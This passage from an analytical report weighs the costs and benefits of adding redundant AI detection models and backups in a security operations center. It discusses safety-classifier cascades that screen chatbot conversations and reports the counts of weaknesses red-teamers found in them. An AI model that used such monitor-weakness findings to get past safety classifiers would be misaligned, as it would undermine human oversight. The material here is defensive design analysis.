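The first measure should count time from when the fault begins, even if nobody notices until later. In the shared example, about four attacks arrive every hour, so if the model silently clears everything and the team takes two hours to gain control, about eight attacks will have gone through unread. Recording separately when staff noticed the fault, understood it and stopped the system would show how long each step took. The team should also report its slowest result, because an average can hide a night shift that never reached the controls.

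The plan for reduced service depends on how fast the team can read alerts manually. If that speed falls from 12 alerts an hour to eight, the team can read only 384 alerts a day across six shifts, so it has to shorten its list or schedule more practice.

Teams can easily inflate the share of drills completed by planning fewer or easier ones. A cancelled drill should count as incomplete, and someone outside the SOC should choose the date and the fault. Bainbridge noted that companies tried to keep operators attentive by making them log readings, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Managers who collect monthly readiness figures could easily do the same, so the team should agree in advance which results will trigger a change, such as extra practice for any shift that misses more than a quarter of its planted attacks.

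## Cost, delay and failures caused by redundancy

For every extra model, a SOC has to pay for its calls, wait for its answers, review its false alarms and retest it whenever the vendor changes it. The model can also fail or cause a failure elsewhere in the system. In the shared example, reviewing false alarms can easily become the largest of these burdens.

### What each extra model adds

Suppose again that 5% of attacks get past every model, that each model misses 10% of attacks in total, and that a flag from any one model raises an alarm. This time, assume that the models raise false alarms independently and an analyst needs five minutes to clear each false alarm.

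| Models | Attacks caught a day | False alarms a day | Extra attacks caught by the last model | Extra false alarms from it | Analyst hours per extra attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 495 | 90 | 495 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 94.7 | 965 | 4.7 | 470 | 8 |
| 3 | 94.99 | 1,412 | 0.25 | 447 | 149 |
| 4 | 95.0 | 1,836 | 0.013 | 424 | about 2,700 |

The second model catches 4.7 more attacks a day and takes about eight hours of analysts' time for each one. The third catches only one more attack every four days but raises nearly as many new false alarms as the second did, so each extra attack takes 149 hours. With a fourth model, each extra attack would take one analyst more than a year of full-time work.

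Nearly all of the benefit of adding a second and third model comes from the second. A SOC that compared three models with one would not notice the jump in hours per extra attack caught when the third is added, because the two added models together average about 15 hours, which might look acceptable.

Under the any-one rule, an extra model also adds less work if its false alarms overlap with those of the other models, because analysts clear each shared alarm only once. If half of each model's false alarms were shared, as in the earlier version of this example, the second model would add about four hours of work per extra attack caught and the third about 79.

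The same calculation gives a stopping rule. Let *A* be the number of attacks a day, *H* the number of harmless alerts, *π* the share of attacks that beat every model, *a* each model's miss rate on the others, and *f* its false-alarm rate. With *k* models already running, the next one adds

extra attacks caught = *A*(1 − *π*)(1 − *a*)*a*ᵏ

extra false alarms = *Hf*(1 − *f*)ᵏ

It is worth adding only if

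extra attacks caught × harm of a miss > extra false alarms × cost of a false alarm + the model's own daily cost

The last term includes calls, upkeep, delay and any new failures. Suppose an analyst's time costs $60 an hour, so a false alarm costs $5. If we leave out the last term for now, each extra attack caught costs about $500 with the second model and $9,000 with the third. If the average missed attack does $2,000 of damage, the SOC should stop at two models.

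Nobody knows the average damage precisely, but a rough estimate is enough to apply the rule. Each further model multiplies the cost per extra attack by (1 − *f*)/*a*, which is about 18 here, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten changes the right number of models by at most one.

The number of extra attacks caught is harder to measure. In a test with 300 attacks, the third model would on average catch fewer than one that the other two missed, and it would have a 47% chance of catching none. Such a test is too small to prove the model useless, but it would still show that the benefit is at most about 1% of attacks, which may be reason enough not to buy the model.

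Adding a model can reduce the number of attacks that analysts see if the SOC can't hire more analysts. The team with six shifts a day can read 576 alerts. With one model, that covers nearly all the flagged alerts and about 89 attacks. With two models, there are 1,060 flagged alerts, and analysts who picked 576 of them at random would see only about 51 attacks. Analysts can avoid this by first reading the alerts that both models flagged. There are about 110 of these, and 85 of them are attacks. If analysts spend the rest of their time on the other alerts, they will see about 90 attacks in total, slightly more than with one model.

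### What the calls cost

Published prices vary widely. *MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) describes a system in which four agents check Python code for security flaws, incorrect behaviour, slow performance and poor style. The system flags the code if either the security or the correctness agent raises a warning. Checking each sample costs $0.46 and takes 55 seconds. About $0.26 of that pays for running the security agent three times instead of once.

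At that price, a model that checked all 10,000 daily alerts would cost $4,600 a day. If it were the second model in the shared example, its calls would cost about twice as much as the analysts' time it required.

Rajan tested the system on 100 flawed functions and 102 repaired ones. It flagged 82.7% of the flawed functions, compared with 65.7% for the security agent alone. But it also flagged 85.0% of the repaired ones, so flagging functions at random would have worked at least as well. A weighted vote lowered the rates to 37.7% and 35.3%, which is hardly better than chance. Rajan argues that the system suits audits of important code, where missing a flaw is worse than wasting a review. On these figures, though, a flag is almost no help in telling whether code is flawed. The test was unusually hard, since a repaired function may differ from the flawed one by a single check, and the system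 might do better on ordinary harmless code.

Larger systems competed in the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' automated systems searched open-source software for flaws and tried to repair them. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task.

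DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines that price as the cost of one success, which could be a demonstrated flaw, a patch, an assessment of a bug report or a bundle of these. ACTION, a research institute linked to one of the finalists, misreads it as the cost of finding and patching a vulnerability. The teams spent $359,000 altogether, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one team patched. That figure is too high as a price for one system, because it includes seven teams' work on the same code and their work on flaws that nobody had planted.

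Language models accounted for only $82,000 of the total, or about four cents for each of 1.9 million queries. Most of the money went on other computing, so a budget that counts only model calls could be far too low. The second-placed team, Trail of Bits (2025), made more than 100,000 of those queries and spent $181 per point scored.

Together, the seven separate systems in the contest found 54 of the 63 planted flaws. All seven missed the other nine (14% of the total).

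### Delay and upkeep

If models run one after another, their response times add up. Running them in parallel is faster. Under the any-one rule, the system can then block a case as soon as one model flags it, but it can't clear a case until the slowest model has finished. Harmless cases, which make up 99% of the traffic in the shared example, therefore wait the longest. If each of three models finishes within a second 99% of the time, and their delays are independent, all three finish within a second only about 97% of the time.

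How much a delay matters depends on the action. An analyst who will open a ticket in an hour won't be affected by a 55-second delay, but that wait is too long for someone logging in. Rajan considers the four-agent system too slow and expensive to check every software change before release.

The cost of upkeep is hard to estimate. If each vendor releases four new versions a year, a security operations center (SOC) using models from three vendors must test 12 updates a year, any of which could change how the models' errors overlap. Adding a vendor also gives another company a copy of the data. Sun and colleagues warn that the web requests their system sends to outside language models could contain personal information and session tokens, which can let someone into a user's account. They suggest running the model privately, which protects the data but gives the SOC another system to maintain.

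### When a cascade saves money

A cascade reduces the cost of calls by sending only some cases to the expensive model. Measure costs in units of one call to that model. If a call to the cheap model costs *x*, and the cascade passes on a share *e* of cases, then

average cost per case = *x* + *e*

This is cheaper than using the expensive model for everything if *x* + *e* is less than 1.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports these costs for a working system of classifiers that screen conversations with Anthropic's Claude models for attempts to get help with chemical, biological and other weapons. In one version, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of conversations. The average cost per conversation was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of the second stage alone. The first stage accounted for 77% of this, so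 halving the cost of the second would have saved only about 12%.

This cascade was 5.4 times cheaper than the single classifier it replaced, but part of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software. Upgrading the classifier without a cascade would have made it three times cheaper, so the cascade contributed a factor of about 1.8. The cascade seemed about as hard to defeat as the single classifier. Paid testers found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts on the cascade and two in 226,000 on the single classifier, though these counts are too small for a precise comparison.

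The researchers then replaced the first stage with a probe, a simple formula that costs almost nothing to run because it uses numbers Claude already calculates while writing an answer. The final system was about 40 times cheaper than the original single classifier. In a trial on live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of conversations, whereas an older system had refused 0.38% and added 23% to computing costs. A system with several layers can therefore cost less and raise fewer false alarms, but this required a first stage that reuses the main model's calculations.

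A cascade also needs a way to choose which cases to pass on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a common method with two thresholds on the probe's score. The probe decides cases outside the two thresholds, and a language model decides those in between. Moving the thresholds further apart raises the cost because the language model handles more cases.

Sending low-confidence answers to a second model works only if the confidence score separates the first model's right answers from its wrong ones. Chen tested this with a cheap model, GPT-5-nano (74.8% accurate), and an expensive one, Claude Opus 4.8 (92.1% accurate). The cheap model answered each question five times, and Chen used the agreement among its answers as the confidence score. A right answer scored higher than a wrong one about 90% of the time. At the same budget, sending the least confident answers to the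 expensive model gave an accuracy 12.1 percentage points higher than sending questions at random.

Chen then added increasing noise to the confidence scores. When the scores were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, the advantage had shrunk to 1.2 points. The two-model cascade still cost less than always using the expensive model, but a random choice would have done almost as well.

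A score that predicts the cheap model's mistakes well can save money by reducing the number of questions sent to the expensive model. To reach 85% accuracy with Chen's two models, a team choosing questions at random would have to send 59% of them to the expensive model. If the scores identified the cheap model's mistakes perfectly, the team would have to send only 11%. Both figures assume that the expensive model is as accurate on the questions it receives as on any others. If it also gets wrong many of the questions that the cheap model gets wrong, passing them on helps less. The cascade also had no advantage for a buyer who only wanted the lowest price per correct answer, since the cheap model alone did just as well.

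In the shared example, a good confidence score would save analysts' time as well as calls to the second model. Suppose the second model checks only the 10% of cleared alerts that the first model was least confident about. It would raise about 47 false alarms instead of 470. If those alerts included 80% of the extra attacks the second model could catch, each one caught would take about one hour of analysts' time instead of eight. If the scores were useless, it would still take eight. An attack that looks completely ordinary would be missed, because the first model would clear it with high confidence and the second would never check it.

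Some second stages aren't worth their cost on certain types of case. When Sun and colleagues had a language model check a scanner's findings, the results with their better instructions varied greatly by type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | False findings removed | Real findings removed |
|---|---|---|
| Injected database commands | 10 of 12 | 13 of 18 |
| Injected scripts | 0 of 4 | 3 of 16 |
| Injected system commands | 0 of 4 | 0 of 18 |
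| Unauthorised file inclusion | 0 of 1 | 0 of 18 |

For the last two types, the model left every finding unchanged, so calling it had no benefit. For injected scripts, it removed only real findings. The counts are small, but a SOC with similar results could skip the second stage for three of the four types without getting worse results.

### How backup workers caused the AWS outage

The costs so far arise even when extra components work as intended. In October 2025, redundant components helped cause a major outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. These components were ordinary automation rather than AI models, but a security system with several automated responders could fail in the same way.

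Computers find AWS's DynamoDB database through DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program writes plans listing the addresses to use, and three identical workers in separate locations put the plans into effect. Any one worker can do the job if the others fail. On the night of 19 October, two of them interfered with each other:

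1. The first worker checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays while applying it.
2. Meanwhile, the planning program produced many newer plans, and the second worker quickly applied one of them.
3. The first worker finally reached the database's main address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check was out of date by then.
4. The second worker ran a routine clean-up that deletes very old plans, and so deleted the plan that was now in use.

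This removed every address for the database in AWS's Northern Virginia region. It also left the records in a state that none of the three workers could repair, so engineers had to do it. They found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the records after about two and a half hours.

Using a single worker would have prevented a race between workers, but it would have left AWS without a backup if that worker's location failed, so using three was not obviously a mistake. However, all three had the same flaw, and each could delete a record that another had just put into use.

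Other safeguards then made the outage worse. The system that checks the health of AWS's load balancers, which share traffic among servers, began testing new servers before their network settings had arrived. Some working equipment failed these tests, and the automatic backup procedure took it out of service. Engineers restored the capacity by switching that procedure off. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, but a program there returned invalid data about customers' accounts. The site could bypass that program only if it failed to respond, so the invalid data locked out legitimate customers.

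The system that manages AWS's servers also became overloaded during recovery. Engineers had no established procedure for this and tried several remedies before restarting parts of the system. The effects on customers' applications continued for more than 14 hours.

AWS switched off the planning program and the workers worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once and to test the recovery of its server manager.

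A SOC with two response agents could have a similar race. One agent might order the isolation of a laptop, but the command gets stuck in a queue. The other investigates, finds the laptop harmless and closes the case. Ten minutes later, the old command goes through and isolates the laptop. Checking the case again just before acting would prevent this, and so would giving only one agent control of each machine. A normal test might never reveal the problem, because it appears only when one agent is unusually slow, so testers would have to delay one on purpose.

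### Sagan's argument about guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could make the sites less secure. Extracts in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* set out the three parts of the argument.

An extra component can damage the others. Sagan gives the example of an aircraft that can fly on one engine, but in which 40% of engine failures, such as explosions, destroy all the other engines too. If each engine fails with a small probability *p*, a single-engine aircraft crashes with probability *p*. With two engines, the probability is about 2 × 0.4*p* = 0.8*p*, because it is very rare for both to fail separately. With three engines, it is about 1.2*p*, higher than with one. Boeing made a similar calculation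 when it chose two engines for its 777.

Adding a guard also adds a risk, because the new guard might be an insider who helps attackers. Adding security software carries a similar risk if the software has enough access to stop the machines it protects, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did.

**Relying on each other.** Guards and analysts, unlike engines, know when they have backups, and they may make less effort if they think someone else will catch what they miss. *Redundancy and Reliability* finds, using a mathematical model, that this free-riding can make a larger team less reliable than a smaller one, even with an unlimited budget.

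**Greater risk-taking.** People may respond to redundancy by taking more risks, which offsets the added safety. Sagan interprets the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger this way. Engineers worried that cold weather would make a rubber seal in a booster rocket fail. Managers approved the launch after an official reminded them that there was a second seal, but the cold affected both. A security operations center might similarly give a response system more authority because a second model checks its decisions, without finding out whether the second model catches the system's mistakes.

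Confidence in backups can also affect training. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a 1982 British Airways flight on which volcanic ash stopped all four engines, which restarted once the aircraft had descended out of the ash. The industry had thought the failure of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault.

### How strong the effect is

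Sagan showed that redundancy can backfire but not how often it does. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, pointed out that the result depends heavily on assumptions for which there were no public data. Sagan's model of people relying on each other starts with one guard who stops 75% of attacks, and each additional guard lowers everyone's individual rate by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried multiplying the rate by 0.85 or 0.95 instead. If one successful guard is enough to stop an attack, the three assumptions give these results:

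| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | over 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, six guards are useless, which seems implausible. Bunn notes that many sites around the world employ large guard forces. Under the other two assumptions, six guards are much better than one, though with a multiplier of 0.85, guards after the third add hardly any benefit.

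Bunn also gives reasons why larger teams may work better. Guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, and a larger force can require two people to be present for critical tasks, which makes it harder for an insider to act alone. A SOC with only one analyst on the night shift can't require a second person to approve wiping a server.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer. Adding guards could make security worse because of insiders, and the problem was larger when guards relied on each other. Greater risk-taking did not reduce security by itself, but it left the site more exposed to insiders. Because the simulation was built on Sagan's hypotheses, it shows that they are consistent with each other, not that real guards behave this way. An earlier version of the paper cites Yellman, who thought Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls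 of redundancy.

### Deciding whether to add a layer

The best reply to Sagan is that redundancy is still worthwhile if the layers are simple, fail in different ways and have passed tests together. The shared example supports adding a second model, but gives little support for adding a third of the same kind.

Simplicity matters because a redundant system needs a mechanism to combine the verdicts or decide which backup takes over. Downer argues that this mechanism can be a single point of failure, and that giving it a backup only creates the need for another mechanism to manage both. In the shared example, if adding a model made the whole pipeline fail open more often, less than four extra minutes of failure a day would let through as many attacks as the third model catches. It would take more than an hour a day to let through as many as the second model catches.

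A backup can also stop working without anyone noticing. Downer gives the example of a spare part in the Boeing 737's rudder control that could fail unnoticed because the system rarely used it. A second detector that has stopped receiving data looks much like one that has found nothing, so a SOC should regularly test it with a harmless case that it ought to flag.

Different worries about an extra layer call for different evidence:

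| Worry | Test |
|---|---|
| It catches nothing new | Count the test attacks that only this layer catches |
| It creates too much work | Count the false alarms that only this layer raises on a normal day's alerts |
| It interferes with other layers | In a test copy of the system, delay it, crash it and make it give wrong answers |
| Reviewers rely on each other | Tell half of them that a colleague will check the same alerts, and compare how many planted attacks each half finds |
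| Managers take more risks | Compare thresholds, staffing and the system's authority before and after adding it |

The fourth test is the hardest to do well. Bunn recommends mock attacks on nuclear sites to measure how a guard force's size affects its performance, but notes that guards know when they are being tested and may not slack off as they would on an ordinary night. A SOC can observe behaviour closer to normal by using the planted attacks described earlier.
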